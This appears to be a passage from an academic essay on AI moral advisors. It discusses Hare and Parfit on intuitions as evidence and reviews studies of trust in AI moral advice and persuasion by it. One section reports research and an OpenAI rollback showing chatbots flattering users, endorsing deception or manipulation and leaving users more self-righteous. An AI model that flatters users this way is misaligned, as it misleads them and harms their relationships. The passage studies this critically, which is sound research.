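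Hare answered objections based on utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications by arguing that our intuitions suit the cases people actually meet but are unreliable in cases where every normal risk is stipulated away. Suppose a sheriff could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man, and nobody would ever find out. We recoil at this, and Hare thinks we should be glad that we do, because a sheriff who was willing to consider it would do far more harm than good over a career.

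This is a good defence, but it doesn't make agreement evidence for utilitarianism. Hare's utilitarian and Ross both expect people to condemn ordinary lies and broken promises, and to recoil in the sheriff's case. If both theories predict the same intuitions everywhere, the intuitions can't favour either. Hare accepted this, and tried to derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral words without relying on intuitions.

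He could still say that his theory explains why we have these duties and not others, which Ross leaves unexplained. Sidgwick's examples of rules that vary with their effects would support that explanation. But Ross could accept that people learned to value promises because promises were useful, and still hold that a promise binds even when keeping it isn't useful, because how we came to hold a conviction doesn't settle what makes it true.

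Bernard Williams objected that nobody can live comfortably at both levels. Being a loyal friend means believing that your friend matters for her own sake, and it is hard to keep believing this while regarding your loyalty as a useful device. Hare thought that people manage this all the time, keeping to a principle under pressure and questioning it later when they are calm. Williams's objection may show that utilitarians would find it uncomfortable to live this way, but their theory could still be true.

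### Parfit's single mountain

Derek Parfit suggested in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of the main moral theories don't really conflict, and that their defenders have been climbing the same mountain on different sides. His argument starts from a revised Kantian principle, that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.

1. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
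2. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles.
3. Nobody's other reasons, including reasons of self-interest, are decisive against choosing them.
4. No significantly different principles are such that everyone has sufficient reason to choose them.
5. Therefore, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit's conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by the principles whose acceptance by everyone would have the best results. He argues that these are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which Scanlon uses as his test of wrongness.

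Critics have concentrated on the third step. The best principles might impose a terrible burden on one person to give many others modest benefits, and it is not obvious that she could rationally choose them. Parfit thinks she could, because he believes it is rational, though not required, to accept a great loss to save several strangers from similar losses. He also doesn't let her object that the acts in question would be wrong, since he is using the argument to determine which acts are wrong. This excludes the reason many Kantians care about most.

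If Parfit is right, agreement with commonsense morality can't favour any of his three theories over the others, because they imply the same verdicts. But it could still favour them over act utilitarianism, which isn't one of the three. For example, Parfit thinks the best principles would forbid doctors to kill one patient secretly and use the organs to save five, because people would be anxious and mistrustful if they knew that doctors accepted a principle allowing it. Act utilitarianism permits the killing if it would stay secret and have no further bad effects. Someone who trusts the commonsense verdict that the killing is wrong therefore has a reason to prefer Parfit's combined theory to act utilitarianism.

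Parfit revised Kant's formula and parts of Scanlon's theory before they converged, often because the original versions had implications that he found implausible. Their convergence is therefore weaker evidence for the combined theory than agreement between independently developed theories would be. It works better as an answer to Sidgwick's worry about disagreement, since a view on which the best Kantians and consequentialists still disagreed would deserve less confidence.

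Suppose a moral model agrees with most people. If the model follows its theory, its builder could take the agreement as modest evidence for the theory on Ross's view, and as a provisional starting point on Rawls's. On Sidgwick's, Singer's or Hare's view, the builder could infer very little about whether the theory is true. On Parfit's view, the builder could not tell which of the best theories the agreement supports.

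## Studies of whether users accept advice that departs from their intuitions

Takeshita and colleagues predicted that people would not want to use a model whose verdicts differed too much from their own. This is an empirical claim that psychologists can test. A user who dislikes a verdict might trust the model less, ignore its advice or stop consulting it. Most experiments have measured either trust or the effect of a single piece of advice, and the amount of disagreement people appear to tolerate differs considerably between the two measures.

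### Trust in utilitarian advisors

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In Study 1, they analysed responses from 1,008 people, who each read two dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, the death was the means of saving the others, as when a man hiding in a cellar smothers a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find the group. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a hospital room holding several people to a room holding one.

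Participants first gave their own verdict and then read an advisor's recommendation. Half read that their advisors were human experts, and half read that they were AI systems. Each advisor either endorsed the killing for the greater good or rejected it on the grounds that killing people is wrong. Participants then rated the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

Study 2 used the same design with 1,030 people, but replaced the side-effect dilemmas with dilemmas about impartial helping. In one, Janet can spend a week building houses for a charity or keep her lonely, housebound mother company. In the other, Simon can give his savings to an effective charity abroad or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

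| Dilemmas | Own verdict utilitarian (%) | Own verdict non-utilitarian (%) | Unsure (%) | Extra distrust of utilitarian advisors, beyond disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, death as a side effect | 70.3 | 18.4 | 11.3 | Reported |
| Study 1, death as a means | 42.3 | 45.7 | 12.0 | Reported |
| Study 2, death as a means | 45 | 47 | 7.1 | Reported |
| Study 2, impartial helping | 21.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 | Not found |

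In both studies, participants trusted AI advisors less than human advisors who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI advisors again, and they put more blame on people who followed the AI's advice. But they tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint of the trust scale.

Agreement with the participant's own verdict mattered much more to trust than whether the advisor was human. Going by the published statistics, agreement explained roughly 17% to 28% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained, while the type of advisor explained 1% to 5%. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because commonsense labels record the majority's verdict, not the individual user's. A model that returned the majority verdict in Study 1 would have contradicted 18% of participants on the side-effect dilemmas and 42% on the others.

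Myers and Everett also report that participants trusted utilitarian advisors slightly less than disagreement alone would explain, at least when the advice was to kill. The published figures leave some doubt about this. For impartial helping, the table lists an F statistic of 74.49 for the type of advice, which would be highly significant, alongside a p-value of 0.861, which is not significant. This could happen if the F statistics were calculated by accounting for the type of advice before agreement. In that case, the F statistics for Study 1 would not separate distrust of utilitarians from disagreement either. The evidence about human utilitarians is stronger. They cite a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries in which political leaders lost trust by endorsing harm for the greater good, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' own views. Leaders gained trust by endorsing impartial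 helping.

People seem to expect utilitarian verdicts from machines. Participants in Study 2 were more surprised by non-utilitarian advice when it came from an AI, and endorsing killing reduced their trust in AI advisors less than their trust in human ones. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI advisor could therefore raise unpopular options that a person would avoid mentioning for fear of the social consequences.

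An AI that matches a user's opinion once may not win lasting trust. Participants who agreed with an AI advisor's advice still expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had given the same advice, as if the AI had been right by luck.

In the last two studies, participants saw whether each advisor's verdict changed when the dilemma changed. Study 3b, with 377 people, used a case in which a man with a bomb will spare an office if James kills one randomly chosen colleague. In one variation Julie replaced James, and in another the killing would save about 1,000 people instead of 5. One advisor always endorsed the killing, one always rejected it, one endorsed it only when it would save about 1,000 people, and one endorsed it only when the killer was a woman.

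Participants most trusted the advisor that always rejected the killing and least trusted the one swayed by the killer's sex. They agreed least often with the consistent utilitarian but did not trust it least, so trust did not depend only on agreement. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the consistent utilitarian as the most likely to be an AI. Myers and Everett had predicted that people would most trust the advisor that responded to the number of lives, but participants trusted it no more than the consistent utilitarian. Study 3a, which used the crying baby dilemma with 189 people, had a similar result but included no consistent utilitarian for comparison.

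### Advice that changes people's answers

People can distrust an advisor and still move towards its view. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers then gave each of 1,851 US residents either the trolley problem or the footbridge dilemma, along with one of ChatGPT's answers. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

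The advice shifted verdicts on both dilemmas, by about the same amount wherever participants believed it came from. On the footbridge dilemma, it changed which verdict the majority gave. Most people normally condemn the push, so this is evidence against the idea that people simply reject counterintuitive advice. Asked by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts that people said they would have given still varied with the advice they had read.

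These results come from only 767 participants, or 41% of those recruited, because the researchers excluded everyone who could not identify both the advisor and its advice afterwards. They had preregistered this rule, and it makes sense for studying people who took the advice in. The results are weaker evidence of how the advice affects people who skim it.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, because trolley problems are rare in life. In one conflict, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the egoistic option to the altruistic one.

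In one study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o but attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the egoistic advice at only 39 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. People evidently moved towards advice they thought was poor, but because every group received advice, the study can't show how far each kind moved them.

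The second study measured answers before and after the advice. Its 490 participants first tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with instructions to be either useful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower. But when AdviceAI then gave sensible-sounding advice on the laptop dilemma or a similar one, participants followed it just as much if it had earlier been useless as if it had been useful. According to the published coefficients, egoistic advice moved answers about 18 points towards the egoistic option in either case.

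In the third study, 663 people received egoistic advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. The version with no reasons recommended selling the laptop online and restated the facts. The absurd version warned that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Advice with no reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the egoistic option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not preregistered a prediction of this backfire and advise caution about it.

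Advice with good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than advice with no reasons. Judging by the averages, it moved answers by about 10 points, roughly 3 more than a bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, or nearly 9 points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of 3 points. But in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants, reported in *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) also found that people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons. Together, the two experiments make a large effect of reasons unlikely, at least for short, one-off advice.

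Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice case by case, if it looks good enough. But "defer" is a strong word for a shift of 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In the groups that received good reasons or none, egoistic advice lowered the average answer from 25 to 17 points above the midpoint, which is still on the altruistic side. The researchers describe the persuasion as far from overriding.

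Some views may also be easier to change than others. In a dissertation that compared AI and human advice, Wolff had people make a decision, read advice and decide again. Advice against the first choice made people much less likely to keep it, especially if that choice had been the utilitarian one in a sacrificial dilemma. A model trained to match popular opinion might therefore lead a minority of users to give up their utilitarian views, which would look like acceptance of the model's advice.

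Nearly all this research examines a single encounter with advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors with military cadets, leaves open whether people who receive advice repeatedly come to adopt the advisor's moral outlook. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises a related worry that a chatbot may pick up its users' moral leanings and reinforce them by repeating them back as advice. If that happened on a large scale, commonsense labels that researchers collected afterwards would partly reflect the advice people had received from models. The agreement rate could then rise even if neither the model nor public opinion had improved.

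### Whether approval tracks quality

People sometimes prefer AI moral advice to an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the two sources did not differ significantly in perceived nuance.

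A smaller comparison used experts as well as lay raters. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, researchers had GPT-4 answer 20 questions from the same column in Appiah's style. They showed the answers, without naming the source, to 18 ethics experts (academics and clergy), 69 business students and 100 online participants. All three groups rated the advice highly, and the people who saw both GPT-4's answer and Appiah's could not tell which was which.

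These ratings are good evidence that people find the advice acceptable, but weaker evidence that the advice is good, because raters may respond to how it is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4's explanations of moral judgments higher than human ones. The study used only ten pairs of explanations, and the human ones came from university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

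Advice can also have faults that raters cannot notice when they see one answer at a time. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports on a study in which language models favoured inaction more strongly than people do. The models also systematically favoured either "yes" or "no" as an answer, which people did not. Each answer might read well on its own, and a rater would see this bias only by comparing the answers given to different wordings of the same question.

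Experiments on flattering chatbots show more clearly that users can approve of poor advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to an agreeable model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

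The last of these findings comes closest to testing Takeshita and colleagues' prediction, because it concerns users' willingness to return. It supports the prediction, but it also shows that pleasing a user is different from agreeing with commonsense morality. Someone who has lied to a partner may want to hear that the lie was justified, although most people would condemn it. A chatbot that took the user's side would win the user's approval but score worse against commonsense labels.

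Myers and Everett write that "good advice is not the same as favorable advice". OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI said that early tests had suggested users liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

### Practical and evidential reasons for agreement

A builder can have a sound practical reason to limit how often a model departs from popular opinion, because the model's advice can't help people who have stopped using it. A utilitarian builder could accept this limit for its consequences, much as Hare's utilitarian follows ordinary principles because doing so has better consequences.

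Suppose a faithful component departs from popular opinion on 10 of 100 cases, the theory is right on all 10, and everyone who keeps using the component follows its advice. If 30% of users stay, the component corrects an average of 3 judgments for each person who first tried it. The builder could retrain it to agree with popular opinion on 6 of those cases, leaving 4 departures. Retraining is worthwhile only if more than 75% of users then stay, because at 75% the retrained component would also correct an average of 3 judgments per person.

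But if popular opinion is right on those 10 cases and the theory is wrong, each departure is a mistake. With 60% of users staying, retraining then reduces the average number of mistakes from 3 to 2.4, so the same figures that were a reason not to retrain are now a reason to do it. The builder has to know which departures are correct before deciding whether to keep them, and the share of users who stay doesn't show that.

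Acceptance would be evidence of truth only if people accepted true verdicts more often than false ones. Krügel and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to assume this. Participants moved towards whichever answer from ChatGPT they read, for or against the sacrifice, though at most one of the two could be right about a given dilemma. They may have moved further towards the right one, but we could tell that from their reactions only if we already knew which one was right.

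Trust ratings are no better as evidence that a component applies its theory faithfully. The number of lives at stake matters under utilitarianism, but participants in Study 3b trusted an advisor that responded to it less than one that never changed its verdict. Users who dislike a verdict also can't tell whether it comes from a misreading of the case or a correct application of the theory, so retraining the component to avoid complaints would remove correct applications along with misreadings.

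### Ways to keep departures without losing users

Builders could change how they present a theory's verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves, for example by showing each theory's verdict beside the combined total. For Simon's donation, a user might see that the utilitarian component favours the charity abroad but is outvoted by the other two, which favour the guide dog. The total alone would not show the minority verdict.

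Krügel and colleagues similarly recommend that chatbots give arguments on both sides along with a caveat. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes a wider argument that such systems should help people reflect instead of acting as authorities. The three philosophy students who saw the MEC model's separate verdicts did not find them a substitute for reasons. The larger experiments gave participants one recommendation at a time, so they don't show whether users would weigh three conflicting verdicts or just follow the total. People readily followed a bare recommendation, so they might follow the total too.

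The effect of giving reasons has been tested most directly. Good reasons did not clearly make advice more persuasive, but participants in Landes and colleagues' third study rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons. Absurd reasons put people off, which is useful because users can discard a verdict when they see that it rests on nonsense. That study did not include plausible but wrong reasons, which are the ones users most need help with.

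A stated reason also helps only if the verdict depends on it. MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics, was designed to meet this condition. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, an ethicist trains the system by rating how strongly each of four duties bears on a case and choosing a response. The system then finds a rule that uses those ratings to account for all the ethicist's choices. A user who dislikes its advice can see which duty was responsible. But MedEthEx can't learn from two trainers who disagree, so it approximates one ethicist's opinion rather than the verdict of a theory.

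Ranking the options has limited promise. With only two options, a ranking contains the same information as a recommendation. Adding MEC's scores would not help if the model normalised them over those two options, since that hides how strongly each theory favours one option over the other. A ranking of three or more options could show a user which alternative came second, but not which theory supported it. In the studies described here, only the same three students compared a ranking with a single answer, and two of them preferred the single answer.

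The remaining option is to flag the departure. The model could tell Simon that most people would choose the guide dog, and that its advice differs because utilitarianism gives a stranger's child the same weight as a child he knows. Some indirect evidence suggests that this could reduce distrust. Myers and Everett cite earlier studies of human advisors in which people distrusted a utilitarian less if he said that the decision had been very difficult. In another study they cite, utilitarians were no longer trusted less when researchers made them seem more predictable. A flag might also have no effect, since telling people that advice came from ChatGPT did almost nothing to reduce its influence, but that label named only the source, whereas a flag would tell users what they would be disagreeing with and why.

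To flag advice that departs from common intuitions, a model needs an estimate of what most people think, and commonsense labels are well suited to this. A builder could train a separate predictor on these labels, as Jiang and colleagues did with Delphi, and compare its output with the theory-based verdict. The model would then explain any disagreement between the two, instead of being trained to eliminate it as an error.

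An experiment could compare all four presentations on cases where the model's advice departs from users' intuitions and philosophers have worked out the theory's verdict in advance. Half of the departures would follow correctly from the theory, and half would come from misreading the facts. Researchers would need to record whose answers changed and who was still using the model some weeks later. They could also check which presentation helped users reject advice based on misread facts while still considering advice that followed from the theory.
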